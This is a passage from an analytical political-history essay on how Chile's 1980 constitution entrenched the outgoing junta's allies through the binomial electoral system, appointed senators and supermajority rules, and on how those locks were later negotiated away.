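Under the 1925 constitution, a majority of the members of both chambers could amend the text. The 1980 constitution raised the general requirement to three fifths of each chamber, with the president's approval, and to two thirds for certain subjects, including the armed forces, the Constitutional Court and the Security Council. The original version also required two successive congresses to approve some of the most sensitive changes. The drafters did not extend that protection to the chapter on amendments, the same gap that Sánchez-Cuenca noticed in Germany's Article 79. The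 1989 reform removed the requirement for a second congress's approval.

Organic constitutional laws, which ranked below the constitution, set the detailed rules on subjects like the electoral system. Changing one required the votes of four sevenths of the members of each chamber, or about 57 per cent.

As Pastor says, none of these figures is extreme by the standards of Europe or North America. But how hard they are to reach depends on who sits in the chamber, which the junta also greatly influenced.

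### Two seats in every district

The binomial system gave every electoral district two seats. Parties could form joint lists of up to two candidates, and each voter chose one candidate. The votes for a list's candidates were added together. If the leading list had more than twice the runner-up's votes, it won both seats. Otherwise, each of the two lists won one seat, which went to its candidate with more votes.

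With only two lists in the race, a coalition needs just over a third of the vote to win one of a district's two seats and just over two thirds to win both. Any votes it gains between those points win it no more seats. A coalition that won 65 per cent of the vote in every district would have half the seats, the same as its opponents with 35 per cent.

The Senate race in western Santiago in December 1989 is the best-known example. The district included many of the capital's poorest areas, and the Concertación, the centre-left coalition that had opposed Pinochet, expected to win easily. Its candidates were Andrés Zaldívar, the president of the Christian Democrats, and Ricardo Lagos, a socialist who had become famous for pointing his finger at the camera as he attacked Pinochet on television. The Independent Democratic Union (UDI), the party closest to the military government, had trouble finding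 an opponent until its founder, Jaime Guzmán, agreed to stand a few days before the deadline.

| Candidate | List | Votes | Share | Elected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrés Zaldívar | Concertación | 408,227 | 31.3% | Yes |
| Ricardo Lagos | Concertación | 399,721 | 30.6% | No |
| Jaime Guzmán | Right | 224,396 | 17.2% | Yes |
| Miguel Otero | Right | 199,856 | 15.3% | No |
| Others | Other lists | 73,269 | 5.6% | No |

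The Concertación's list had 807,948 votes and the right's had 424,252. The Concertación was 40,556 votes short of the 848,504 it needed to double the right's total, so the second seat went to the right. Lagos lost even though he had received 175,325 more votes than Guzmán.

If about 13,500 voters, roughly one in a hundred, had switched from the right's list to the Concertación's, Lagos would have entered the Senate. The Concertación needed twice the right's vote to win both seats, so each switch would have reduced its shortfall by three votes. Votes for other lists did little harm to the right, which won half the district's seats with 32.5 per cent of the vote, slightly less than a third. In the thinly populated far south, a candidate of the right entered the Senate with fewer than 9,000 votes.

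### The Senate in March 1990

The Concertación won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate and the right won 16. Nine designated senators brought the total to 47. If all nine sided with the right, it had 25 votes to the Concertación's 22.

In a Senate of 47, rounding up to whole senators, a majority is 24 votes, four sevenths is 27, three fifths is 29 and two thirds is 32. The next table compares these thresholds with the votes the Concertación would have needed in a Senate of only elected members. The last column shows how many designated senators the right needed to defeat a proposal, assuming its own 16 senators voted together.

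| To pass | Needed from 38 elected senators | Concertación's 22 votes | Needed from all 47 | Concertación's 22 votes | Designated senators the right needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary law (majority of members) | 20 | 2 to spare | 24 | 2 short | 8 of 9 |
| An organic constitutional law (4/7) | 22 | Exactly enough | 27 | 5 short | 5 of 9 |
| Most constitutional amendments (3/5) | 23 | 1 short | 29 | 7 short | 3 of 9 |
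| The most protected amendments (2/3) | 26 | 4 short | 32 | 10 short | None |

The designated senators mattered most for ordinary and organic laws, which the Concertación could otherwise have passed in the Senate on its own. But it needed only two of them to change sides to pass an ordinary law, so they protected the right on those votes only while they stayed united. The right did not need them to block the most protected amendments, because even with all nine, the Concertación would have had 31 votes, one too few.

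The Senate was originally designed to have 26 elected members, two for each of Chile's thirteen regions, and the same nine appointees. If each coalition had won one seat in every region, the right and the appointees together would have had 22 of the 35 votes. That was more than the three fifths needed to pass most constitutional amendments in the Senate, even if the coalition that won the election voted unanimously against them. The 1989 reform reduced the appointees' share of the vote by adding twelve elected seats.

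The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had no appointed members. According to Londregan (2000), in *Legislative Institutions in the Constitution of 1980*, the right won about 42 per cent of the elected seats in each chamber. That left everyone else with about 70 of the Chamber's 120 seats, close to the 69 needed to pass an organic law but short of the 72 needed to amend the constitution.

### What other electoral systems would have done

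How much the binomial system helped the right depends on the alternative it is compared with. Pastor cites simulations of the 1989 election with one seat per district, in which the Concertación would have won 55 of 60 seats in the Chamber and all 19 elected seats in the Senate. With nine designated senators added, it would have had 19 of 28 Senate votes, just enough for a two-thirds majority, and could have dismantled the whole structure in its first year.

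The binomial system gave the right little advantage in 1989 over proportional representation, which Chile had used before the coup. Pinochet had won about 43 per cent of the vote in the 1988 plebiscite. That share of the 38 elected Senate seats would be 16.3, and the right won 16. The system was valuable to the right as protection against losing support, because the right could lose a fifth of Pinochet's voters and still win almost as many seats. Hungary's Fidesz had no such protection when it lost in 2026.

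The binomial system mainly hurt small parties outside the two coalitions. It kept the Communists out of Congress although they won 5 to 7 per cent of the national vote, according to *Chile*, a case study by ACE, a network of electoral experts.

District boundaries gave a further advantage in the Chamber. The 20 least populated districts elected 40 deputies, while the seven most populated urban districts, which had about the same total population, elected 14. Pinochet had done better in the countryside than in the cities.

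### Who thought of it, and when

Pastor, who interviewed people involved and read the official records, shows that the binomial system predated Pinochet's defeat in 1988. Arturo Marín, a lawyer who was secretary to a government subcommittee on electoral law, proposed it at the subcommittee's first meeting in 1984. ACE, however, describes the system as a response to the defeat, and many Chileans have assumed the same.

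Marín blamed proportional representation for the crisis of 1973. With so many parties, he argued, the Christian Democrats could pass for a centre party while following the policies of the left. His example was a retired grandmother who valued her small house, voted for a Christian Democrat because he seemed Catholic and moderate, and then got expropriations and price controls. Marín argued that two seats per district would force parties to merge into two blocs and make the choice clearer to voters. Pastor finds this argument paternalistic and doubts the history behind it, since most scholars describe the Christian Democrats as a centre party with its own ideology.

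Marín also considered single-seat districts, which would have produced two blocs at least as quickly. He rejected them because the opposition would probably win every seat in the first free election. So the system's designers were planning for defeat four years before it happened. In a 1986 lecture, Marín admitted that the left might still win enough seats to destroy the "pillars of the regime". If so, he said, the right could rely on the continued presence of the armed forces in politics.

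The proposal for a binomial system was then nearly dropped. Pinochet never answered the subcommittee's note recommending it, and a second commission approved it only narrowly after Fernández and Guzmán defended it. In mid-1988 Pinochet sent the junta a different plan, which would have divided the country into four large regions with equal numbers of deputies and left Santiago badly under-represented. After he lost the plebiscite, Marín and a new interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, persuaded him to go back to the binomial system. They had technicians redraw the districts soon after the plebiscite had shown how much support the government had in every precinct.

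Lagos accused the government of fitting the map to the plebiscite results, and Pastor agrees. But he thinks the binomial system was better for the Concertación than the plan it replaced. The junta adopted the binomial system on 26 May 1989, about seven months before the election.

### Laws for a government that was leaving

The electoral law was one of several that the junta passed between its defeat in October 1988 and the handover on 11 March 1990. Chileans call them *leyes de amarre*, or tying-up laws.

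A law of October 1989 made the central bank autonomous and gave its five board members ten-year terms, with staggered expiry dates for the first board so that no president could replace them all at once. The constitution already forbade the bank to lend money to the government. Economists had a respectable argument for these rules, the same one that explains the Czech rule on the central bank. That argument does not explain the timing as well, because the junta had controlled monetary policy for sixteen years and gave it up five months before leaving. After negotiations with the Concertación, the junta compromised on the first board, appointing two directors acceptable to each side and a bank president acceptable to both.

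A new civil service statute, also from 1989, gave career officials job security. Many democracies protect civil servants from politicians in similar ways. In Chile, the statute also meant that the new government would have to work with many officials the old one had hired, and could choose only a limited number of senior officials itself.

The education law appeared in the official gazette on 10 March 1990, the day before Aylwin took office. It set the conditions for opening and running schools and universities, and gave private providers the broad freedom that Guzmán had argued for. Because it was an organic constitutional law, changing it required a four-sevenths vote, which meant 27 senators. The law on the central bank had the same protection.

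These laws barely constrained the junta while it held power. The education law bound it for one day, and the binomial formula never applied to it because its members did not stand for election.

### How the appointed senators changed the result

Aylwin's government tried to abolish the designated senators, replace the binomial system and restore the president's power to dismiss commanders. It failed each time because the amendments needed votes from the right. In August 1991 Aylwin announced that Chile's transition to democracy was complete. Two years later, after the army had made a public show of force and Congress had blocked his reforms, he retracted that statement.

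The effect on ordinary laws is less visible, because a government that expects to lose a vote often changes the bill first. Londregan's chapter comes from a book that uses the recorded votes of Senate committees, including those on labour, education and the constitution, to study this effect. These votes make it possible to compare the positions of Socialists, Christian Democrats, UDI senators and Pinochet's appointees. Londregan calls the Senate the place where bills "are made or broken", and says that it set the pace at which policies and institutions changed. He attributes the right's control of the Senate to the designated senators and the binomial system.

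A few appointed senators can change the content of the bills that pass. Suppose all the senators line up from left to right by their views on workers' rights. In a Senate with only the 38 elected members, a bill needs 20 votes. The Concertación has 22, so the government can write a bill to suit its own twentieth senator and ignore everyone to that senator's right. Adding the nine designated senators brings the Senate to 47 members, and a bill then needs 24 votes. If the designated senators all stand to the right of the Concertación, the twenty-fourth senator is two places to the right of the coalition's most conservative member. The government has to offer that senator something better than the existing law, which the junta left in place.

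Treating the designated senators as a single bloc exaggerates their effect on some bills, because they did not always vote together. But ACE reports that most of them supported the right, and that the Concertación never controlled the Senate in the 1990s even though it won the most votes in every election.

One part of the constitution, its strong presidency, helped the new government. Pinochet had given the office great powers, presumably because he expected to use them, and Aylwin inherited them. Only the president could propose laws on taxes, social welfare and the budget. Congress could reduce spending but not increase it, and if it missed the budget deadline, the president's proposal took effect automatically. The constitution therefore constrained the government less on annual spending than on the laws governing the army, schools and elections.

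### The case that the design brought stability

Guzmán's defenders say critics forget his aims. Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2023), the foundation that promotes his ideas, argues that he persuaded the junta to establish stable democratic institutions and a timetable for returning to them, then worked to hold it to that timetable. Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2019) credits the original design with helping Chile modernise and develop. Rinke and Kressel report that many Chilean conservatives associate the constitution with political calm and the country's economic "miracle".

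Chile made a peaceful transition to a stable democracy. Montes and Vial call the system of 1990 "sub-minimal" as a democracy, but accept that an authoritarian constitution can lead to a stable democracy. They argue that the constitution's restrictions slowed political, social and economic reform without preventing it. But they credit Chile's stability to well-organised parties, capable leaders and a long tradition of obeying the law, which let democratic politicians work around the constitution. They advise other countries not to copy it.

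The constitution's restrictions on elected majorities may also have helped the transition by giving the army and the right enough security to accept defeat. Pastor describes the Concertación as having reluctantly accepted most of the system to secure a peaceful handover. It is hard to tell from one country whether weaker restrictions would have been enough.

Supporters of the binomial system made the narrower claim that it made Chile governable by producing two large coalitions. ACE answers that the Concertación existed before the system. Its parties had come together to defeat Pinochet, and their leaders had learned to cooperate from the disaster of 1973. That is a good objection about the coalition's origin, but the system may still have helped keep it together, because a party that left would have struggled to win any seats. Marín's prediction that two-seat districts would pull candidates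 towards the centre is also in doubt. Magar and colleagues, whose work Pastor cites, built a mathematical model in which candidates do better by moving away from the average voter, since each coalition can usually count on one seat without winning the middle.

The designated senators were the hardest part of the system to defend in principle. In 1999 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights ruled on a complaint from Andrés Aylwin, the former president's brother, and other Chileans. Carnota (2020), in *La Comisión Interamericana de Derechos Humanos como guardiana de la democracia chilena*, reports that the complainants called the unelected senators a *cerrojo*, or bolt, that made it practically impossible to change the undemocratic parts of the constitution. By then Pinochet had his life seat, and voters had not chosen ten of the 48 senators. The Commission said that countries may organise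 their institutions as they like as long as they respect the rights in the American Convention on Human Rights, and found that Chile had violated the rights to political participation and equality. In its reply, the Chilean government said that it wanted to abolish the seats but the Senate would not let it.

Ortúzar's commission made its most serious argument about Allende, telling the junta that the old constitution had let a minority take power and bring the country to chaos. Many Chileans who disliked the dictatorship could agree that a president elected with 36 per cent of the vote, as Allende was, should not remake the economy. A separate provision of the 1980 constitution addressed that problem by requiring a second round whenever no presidential candidate won more than half the vote. Aylwin won more than half in the first round, but he still faced a Senate in which Pinochet's appointees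 could deprive his coalition of its majority.

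## Whether the Chilean junta also bound itself

The constitution that restrained Chile's elected governments also required a vote in 1988 on whether Pinochet should stay in power. He lost, and seventeen months later he handed over the presidency. This makes Chile the hardest case to reconcile with Seip's remark that people in politics only try to bind others.

In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), Barros argues that the standard reason for thinking a dictator cannot bind himself does not apply to Chile, because no single person there could change the rules. The standard reason is that a dictator can change any rule that restricts him, or break it without punishment, so nobody has reason to think he will obey it. Barros traces this reasoning to Thomas Hobbes and Jean Bodin, early theorists of sovereignty. Elster used it to explain why Chinese farmers in the 1980s did not trust their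 leaders' promises.

### Four commanders and a rule of unanimity

Chile's army, navy and air force had always been separate services, and none commanded the others. After the coup, their commanders and the head of the national police, the Carabineros, had to share power. According to Barros, they needed rules for doing so almost at once.

The junta's members originally planned to rotate its presidency every year, but Pinochet, who led the oldest service, kept it. In June 1974 the junta adopted a statute that gave him executive power and left lawmaking to the junta as a whole. He remained a member of the junta, which could pass laws only by unanimous vote.

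Valenzuela thinks the junta's unanimity rule made Pinochet supreme, since he ran the government and could also veto any law. Barros stresses that the other three junta members could veto his laws too. Both are right about the rule, because unanimity protects whatever arrangement already exists. It helped Pinochet keep the presidency but stopped him from making laws alone.

Barros began his research believing that Pinochet ruled alone. He gradually changed his mind as he read the junta's records, including transcripts of its secret meetings. A retired officer lent him these a few volumes at a time, from the boot of a car in central Santiago.

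Pinochet's dismissal of the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, from the junta in 1978 is hard to reconcile with Barros's argument, because it showed that Pinochet could end a commander's veto by removing him. Leigh had opposed a plebiscite in which Pinochet asked voters to support him against foreign criticism of his human rights record. Valenzuela considers the legal grounds for the dismissal questionable. Pinochet also removed the comptroller general, who had opposed the same vote. But Barros finds that the navy and air force commanders successfully resisted Pinochet's attempts to take over lawmaking, and he sees the 1980 constitution as the compromise that settled this conflict.

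These limits protected the commanders from one another but did little for anyone else. A decree of December 1973 provided that any new law that conflicted with the 1925 constitution automatically amended it. Barros himself shows that no institution could stop the junta when its members agreed, and that the courts failed to protect people from the repression after the coup.

### What changed in 1981

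The new constitution took effect on 11 March 1981, but its 29 transitional articles suspended most of the permanent text. They made Pinochet president for eight years and left lawmaking to the junta, where his seat went to another army general whom he could replace at any time. They also let the president arrest people without a court order and expel opponents. The opposition dismissed the constitution as a façade, a reaction Barros describes in the chapter *Even Custom Shoes Bind* (2002).

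Two of the new rules did restrict the junta. It could no longer amend the constitution without approval in a plebiscite. The Constitutional Court, which began work immediately, had to review every organic constitutional law, including the laws on elections and parties that the permanent constitution needed to function.

The transitional articles also set up the 1988 plebiscite, though not to restrain Pinochet. He had apparently wanted sixteen uninterrupted years in office, but his advisers told him this would look bad in Chile and abroad and suggested a vote on a single candidate halfway through. Pinochet had no reason to expect defeat, having won the plebiscites of 1978 and 1980 under conditions he controlled. But once the rule was in force, the junta could not lawfully cancel the vote without winning another plebiscite.

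### The court's rulings on the election laws

The most important ruling concerned the electoral tribunal, which would certify election results and whose members were mostly chosen by the Supreme Court. The justice minister, Hugo Rosende, argued that the new electoral laws should apply only after the next presidential term had begun. The government could then have held the plebiscite as it had in 1980, with no electoral register and no independent check on the count.

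The Constitutional Court rejected this position on 24 September 1985, in a judgment that Cruz-Coke Ossa examines in *La sentencia del Tribunal Constitucional de 24 de septiembre de 1985*. According to J. Samuel Valenzuela, the court reasoned that the permanent electoral rules should govern the plebiscite because it would choose a president for the term in which the permanent constitution came fully into force. The National Security Council, in which Pinochet and the junta had a majority, had appointed the judge with the most influence on the decision, Eugenio Valenzuela. He later said that the plebiscite had to be transparent to be constitutional.

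The junta complied, publishing the *Ley Orgánica Constitucional sobre el Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones* (1985), the law on the electoral tribunal, on 15 November. It did so perhaps partly because it needed the constitution for its own defence. The economy had shrunk by about 15 per cent in 1982 and 1983, and large protests had broken out. Pinochet had responded to calls for his resignation by making defence of the constitution a basic mission of the armed forces, so he could not easily defy a court that the constitution had created. Unlike Barros's explanation, this one does not depend on rivalry among the commanders.

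Cea Egaña, in *Influencia del Tribunal Constitucional en el proceso de institucionalización política*, credits five of the court's rulings with making the coming vote legitimate. Among other things, the rulings ensured that parties could organise in time and that the government could not use a state of emergency to suspend political speech.

One of the five, on 5 April 1988, sent the voting law back to the junta. Cea Egaña (1988), in *Marco jurídico-político del plebiscito de 1988*, reports that the court demanded equal treatment of the two sides' campaign advertising and a date for free elections if Pinochet lost. The vote had to take place 30 to 60 days after the commanders proposed a candidate, and the government could have started that period by privately notifying the president. The court also ruled that the commanders were making their proposal to the country, so the period began only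 when the official gazette published it.

However, the court could not review a law on its own initiative, and Cea Egaña identifies three 1987 laws that the junta kept from it by not classifying them as organic. One of them extended the constitution's ban on Marxist and other "totalitarian" doctrines to the media.

### The plebiscite of October 1988

The opposition had long called the constitution illegitimate, but from late 1986 Patricio Aylwin and others considered using its plebiscite to defeat Pinochet. They could not be sure he would accept the result. In August 1987 he described the vote as a "consultation" rather than an election, which Cea Egaña feared might be an excuse to ignore it. Within a week Admiral José Toribio Merino, the navy commander, explained that Pinochet meant only that voters would approve or reject the candidate.

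The four commanders met on 30 August 1988 and unanimously nominated Pinochet. Fernando Matthei, who had replaced Leigh as head of the air force, would have preferred another candidate, but later said that none of the commanders had been willing to divide the armed forces. Valenzuela concludes that Pinochet imposed himself on his colleagues, and the episode suggests that they avoided using their vetoes when military unity was at stake.

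The government had lifted the states of emergency three days earlier, after keeping at least one in force for almost all of its rule. It ended exile on 1 September. The opposition got fifteen minutes of free television a day, at eleven at night, while the government used the rest of the schedule for its own propaganda.

On 5 October, 97.6 per cent of registered voters took part. The electoral tribunal's final count, in the Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones' *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (1988), was as follows:

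| | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No | 3,967,579 | 54.71% |
| Yes | 3,119,110 | 43.01% |
| Spoiled | 94,594 | 1.31% |
| Blank | 70,660 | 0.97% |

Pinochet won in only two of the thirteen regions. The tribunal decided 22 complaints before it proclaimed the result on 8 November.

### The night of the count

On the evening of the vote, the government released early figures that showed Pinochet ahead. It stopped releasing them when the count turned against him, and some officials looked for a way to produce a larger total that still had him winning. The opposition had observers at the polling stations and was doing its own count. At about nine o'clock its campaign chief, Genaro Arriagada, published its figures, although he had promised the government to wait until he had results for half a million votes. He feared that government supporters would come out to celebrate, clash with opponents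 and give Pinochet a pretext to suspend the count.

American intelligence reports suggest that Pinochet wanted such clashes. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, a CIA informant reported that the Carabineros refused an order to lift their cordon against street demonstrations. Pinochet then called the commanders to the presidential palace at about one in the morning. On his way in, Matthei told a journalist that the "No" had won. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting The Night* describes this statement as intended to limit Pinochet's options.

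Inside, the interior minister, Sergio Fernández, argued that 43 per cent was really a victory. Pinochet asked the commanders to sign a document giving him extraordinary powers, and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei said he would "under no circumstances" agree, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chile's Pinochet wanted anti-vote violence*. The other commanders also refused, the BBC reports in *Chile's Gen Pinochet 'tried to cling to power' in 1988*. The government conceded after two o'clock.

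The details of the meeting are less certain than the outcome. The American account relies at least partly on what Matthei told people, and he had reason to make himself look brave. Valenzuela uses a Chilean newspaper's reconstruction, which also describes a document and a refusal, but he warns that it may not be entirely reliable about the conversation in Pinochet's office. In that version, the commanders told Pinochet that the important thing was to follow the constitution. When the army's deputy commander later said his troops were ready, Pinochet answered that the constitution would be obeyed.

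### How much the constitution explains

The document is good evidence for Barros's argument, because a ruler with absolute power would not have needed his colleagues' signatures. But Pinochet may have wanted their troops more than their legal consent. If so, the existence of separate armed services stopped him, and might have done so without any constitution. According to the foreword to Barros's book, the two restraints are connected, since only a divided government can be limited, and it stays within rules because no part of it can act without the others.

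The constitution itself mattered most clearly before election night. It set a deadline for the vote, specified what would happen if Pinochet lost, and created the court that insisted on a register, observers and an independent tribunal. Without these rules, the commanders might never have had to decide whether to accept his defeat.

The opposition still had to use the rules. Registration was voluntary, and its campaigners helped bring registration to about 90 per cent of the voting-age population. Thousands of volunteers reported results to its counting centres, so in 1988 it had its own count to compare with the official one, and Matthei could say that its figures were correct. The regime's critics had no such count in 1980, though they could list the defects of that vote.

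Foreign pressure helped too. The American ambassador, Harry Barnes, urged members of the junta, though not Pinochet, to hold a clean vote and to wait until most adults had registered. In the two years before the plebiscite, the opposition received about $5 million from American sources, which helped pay for polling, television advertisements, fax machines and computers. American officials also warned Chilean leaders against violence (Associated Press, 2013). This pressure is hard to separate from the divisions among the commanders, since it worked partly by giving them another reason to refuse. According to History News Network, officials of Pinochet's own regime had revealed his plan to American agents and election monitors.

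Pinochet's overconfidence also mattered. The economy was growing and the government's polls predicted that he would win, so he may have allowed a fair vote because he saw no risk in it. That helps to explain why he tolerated the court's rulings, but not why he gave way after losing. The commanders' refusal is the best explanation for his giving way, and it supports Barros's claim that Pinochet did not rule alone better than it supports the idea that written rules restrained him.

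Pinochet's respect for the rules was also conditional. In October 1989 he warned that "if someone touches one of my men, the rule of law is over". The remark opens *Power, Rules, and Compliance* (2003), a chapter in a book edited by Maravall and Przeworski.

### One constitution, two sets of rules

The three questions about locks give different answers for the two parts of the constitution:

| | Transitional articles | Permanent articles |
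|---|---|---|
| Do they forbid what their makers would otherwise do? | Yes. The junta had amended the old constitution by decree and held plebiscites without safeguards. | Mostly no. They restrict policies that the junta's opponents favoured. |
| Do they bite while their makers hold power? | Yes, from March 1981 | Hardly, because most took effect in March 1990 |
| Who can release the bond? | The junta and the president, with the voters' approval | Large majorities in both chambers, which in practice needed votes from the right |

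Whether the junta bound itself through the transitional articles depends partly on how the court interpreted them. The junta deliberately gave up its power to amend the constitution alone, but it did not expect the court to apply the permanent electoral laws to the plebiscite. Elster's early definition of self-binding required a deliberate act, so by that standard the junta bound itself on amendments but not to a fair vote, which was an unintended result.

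Even the deliberate part does not fully refute Seip, because the junta bound itself as a body through its members' attempts to bind one another. On Barros's account, the navy and air force commanders wanted rules that would limit Pinochet, and they accepted limits on themselves to get them.

The permanent articles may also have made the transitional ones easier to obey. Suppose staying in power is worth 10 points to Pinochet, leaving under the permanent constitution is worth 6 because of its locks, and a failed attempt to annul the vote is worth nothing. He should try only if his chance of success is above 60 per cent. A commander who cares less about keeping Pinochet in office might value his staying at 7 and his leaving at 6, and would need a chance above about 86 per cent. If the chance is 75 per cent, Pinochet would want to annul the vote but the commander would refuse.

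Without the locks, leaving would be worth only 2 points to each of them. Their thresholds would fall to 20 and 29 per cent, and both would try. These numbers are invented, and the commanders may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows how rules that protect departing rulers can also make them more willing to accept defeat.

After the plebiscite, the limits the junta had placed on itself hindered its plans for its successors. The permanent constitution gave the president an eight-year term, which had suited the government while it expected Pinochet to be president. Once an opponent was likely to win, the government and its allies wanted to halve the term. That required another plebiscite, which they were unlikely to win without the opposition's support.

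## How Chile's locks were removed and what lasted

The need for another plebiscite gave the opposition leverage. Within ten days of Pinochet's defeat in October 1988, the Concertación called for a fully elected Congress, easier amendments, more civilians on the National Security Council, presidential power to dismiss commanders, and the repeal of Article 8, which banned Marxist parties. The government answered that nobody would "dismantle" the constitution, but that it would consider "improvements".

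### The bargain of 1989

National Renewal, the more moderate of the two main right-wing parties, kept the talks going. According to Montes and Vial, its younger leaders thought that a very authoritarian constitution would make it harder to defend conservative values and economic freedom in elections. In January 1989 the party and the Concertación set up a commission of ten constitutional experts. In April the commission proposed adopting proportional representation and abolishing every appointed seat except those of former presidents.

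The government's own list of 19 improvements left the Senate alone and kept the rule that two successive congresses had to approve the most sensitive amendments. When the Concertación refused it, the government broke off the talks. National Renewal then suggested diluting the appointed senators instead of removing them, and by the end of May the two sides had a deal:

| Subject | What the Concertación wanted | What it got |
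|---|---|---|
| Senate | No appointed members | Nine appointed members, but 38 elected ones instead of 26 |
| Most protected amendments | An easier procedure | Approval by one congress instead of two, but by two thirds instead of three fifths |
| National Security Council | A civilian majority | Four civilians and four officers |
| Article 8 | Repeal | Repeal |
| Armed forces | A president who could dismiss commanders | No such power, and a four-sevenths threshold for changing the rules on military careers |

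The appointees' share of the Senate fell from 26 to 19 per cent. In July, 85 per cent of voters approved the package. Rinke and Kressel give 91 per cent, which is the result if blank and spoiled ballots are excluded. Among the larger parties, only the Communists campaigned against it.

Pinochet accepted the deal because he could get better terms while still in office than he could from an elected government later. It is less obvious why the Concertación, which was about to win an election, settled for so little. Montes and Vial think fear was one reason, since Pinochet would still command the army. The second-congress rule was another, because it would have blocked some changes for years if the Concertación had waited.

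They also suggest that some Concertación leaders saw a use for a hostile Senate. After sixteen years of military rule, their supporters would want higher wages, stronger unions and a bigger welfare state, and these leaders feared that meeting all these demands at once would hurt growth and raise inflation. A Senate controlled by the right would block such demands and take the blame, so Pinochet's lock also served these leaders as a precommitment against their own voters' demands.

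### Why the right gave up its appointed senators

Concertación governments tried and failed at least four times in the 1990s to remove the remaining locks. The amendments that passed suited the right. Aylwin's government would have appointed more than 300 mayors under the rules it inherited, and mayors are valuable allies at election time. The right therefore agreed in 1991 to let voters elect municipal councils. A 1997 amendment required two thirds of the Senate to approve each new Supreme Court judge, which gave the right a veto.

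The right eventually turned against the appointed seats out of the same self-interest. The president filled two of the nine, and the first appointees' terms ran out in 1998, when the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei Ruiz-Tagle was president. Frei became a senator for life when he left office in 2000, and his successor, Ricardo Lagos, would qualify in 2006. The Supreme Court and the Security Council chose the other seven, but each year more judges and commanders owed their promotions to Concertación governments.

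In the Senate of March 1990, the nine appointed seats could give the right a 25 to 22 lead. If a Concertación president filled two of those seats with allies, the coalition would lead by 24 to 23, and life seats for Frei and Lagos would make it 26 to 23. The elected balance changed a little between elections, but the appointed seats were shifting toward the Concertación.

The next eight-year appointments to the Senate were due in 2006, and polls in 2005 suggested that the Concertación would win a fourth straight presidential election. Senators from both right-wing parties had proposed abolishing the appointed seats in July 2000, a few months after Lagos narrowly beat their candidate. The Senate approved a broad reform in November 2004 and the Chamber of Deputies in May 2005, and it became law later that year. It created a fully elected Senate, let the president dismiss commanders, and turned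 the Security Council into an advisory body. The right, which had been in opposition for fifteen years, got stronger powers for Congress to question ministers and investigate the government.

Pinochet's disgrace also played a part. British police had detained him in London for more than a year over human rights crimes, and US investigators later found that he had more than $15 million in secret bank accounts. Right-wing politicians wanted to distance themselves from him, and a new generation of officers wanted to restore the army's reputation. But in the same negotiations the right refused to give up the binomial system, which was just as much a legacy of the dictatorship. The most likely reason is that the right still gained seats from it.

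### The end of the binomial system

The Concertación officially wanted proportional representation, but it had little reason to hurry because a fairer system would have taken seats from its own candidates and made quarrels among its parties more likely. The political scientist Camila Vergara argues in New Left Review that the binomial system survived in 2005 because it had come to benefit the coalition by the time Lagos took office.

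Niemann Peralta (2020), in *A Comprehensive Approach to the Study of Electoral Reform*, distinguishes what made the 2015 change possible from what triggered it. Five earlier reforms made it possible. Two, both from 1989, added elected senators and lowered the threshold for organic constitutional laws. The third abolished appointed and life senators in 2005. The other two removed the fixed size of each chamber from the constitution, so that a new electoral law could add seats.

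Mass protests during Sebastián Piñera's first presidency, from 2010 to 2014, created demand for large reforms and divided the right. National Renewal began to work with the Christian Democrats on a new electoral system. In the 2013 elections, Michelle Bachelet won the presidency, and her coalition of the Concertación's parties and the Communists won enough seats to pass the reform. Congress approved it in her first year.

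The new system kept the old counting method, the D'Hondt formula, but made the districts larger. Under D'Hondt, officials divide each list's votes by one, two, three and so on, and give the seats to the largest results. In a two-seat district, this is the same as the binomial rule, because the leading list wins both seats only if half its votes exceed the runner-up's total. The Chamber now has 155 deputies from 28 districts, an average of about 5.5 per district.

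Suppose three lists win 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the vote in one district. With two seats, the two larger lists win one each and the third gets nothing. With five seats, the three lists win two, two and one.

The Chamber also grew by 35 seats, which made it easier for sitting deputies to vote for a reform that put their own seats at risk. Vergara is more critical, arguing that the new district boundaries left some voters under-represented and that the D'Hondt formula still favours the big coalitions.

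### From street protests to a convention

In October 2019 a small rise in metro fares in Santiago set off huge protests about inequality, some of them violent. On 15 November most of the main parties signed an agreement to let voters decide whether to replace the constitution. Piñera, who was president again, had opposed this. Negretto (2021), in *Deepening Democracy?*, reports that Piñera's government gave way but secured one safeguard, a rule that two thirds of the constitutional convention had to approve every provision.

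In October 2020, 78 per cent of voters supported a new constitution, and 79 per cent wanted an elected convention to write it instead of one that included members of Congress. In May 2021 the right won 37 of the convention's 155 seats, fewer than the 52 it needed to block a two-thirds majority. Independents won 48, partly because the rules let them form their own lists.

On 4 September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected the convention's draft. Rinke and Kressel list the usual explanations: the draft was very progressive and needlessly complicated, the convention's members lacked political experience, and the right campaigned aggressively against it.

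Days before the vote, Congress lowered the threshold for amending the 1980 constitution to four sevenths. Undurraga Valdés (2026), in *From Upheaval to Uncertainty*, explains that the measure was meant to encourage people to reject the draft, by showing that the old text could change gradually. In January 2023 Congress also lowered the threshold for organic constitutional laws, to an absolute majority. The combined effect on the Senate is as follows:

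| Votes needed in the Senate | 1990 (38 elected and 9 appointed members) | Since 2023 (50 elected members) |
|---|---|---|
| Organic constitutional law | 27 | 26 |
| Most constitutional amendments | 29 | 29 |
| Most protected amendments | 32 | 29 |

The numbers have changed less than one might expect. The larger change is that voters now elect every senator, under a more proportional system.

Chile then tried again, with tighter limits on what the drafters could change. The Republican Party came first in the May 2023 election for a new drafting council. José Antonio Kast had founded it to the right of the traditional right-wing parties, and together they had more than the three fifths needed to pass provisions without the left. The council's draft included a clause on the right to life of the unborn and promised to develop social rights "through state and private institutions", according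 to Constitute Project's *Chile 2023* (2023). On 17 December 2023 about 56 per cent of voters rejected it.

### What the two rejections show about consent

Chileans have now twice chosen the 1980 constitution over an alternative in a free vote, a choice they did not have in 1980. Each vote offered only one draft, so people could prefer the existing text to both drafts and still want to replace it. The votes therefore do not prove consent, although some of the constitution's defenders say they do.

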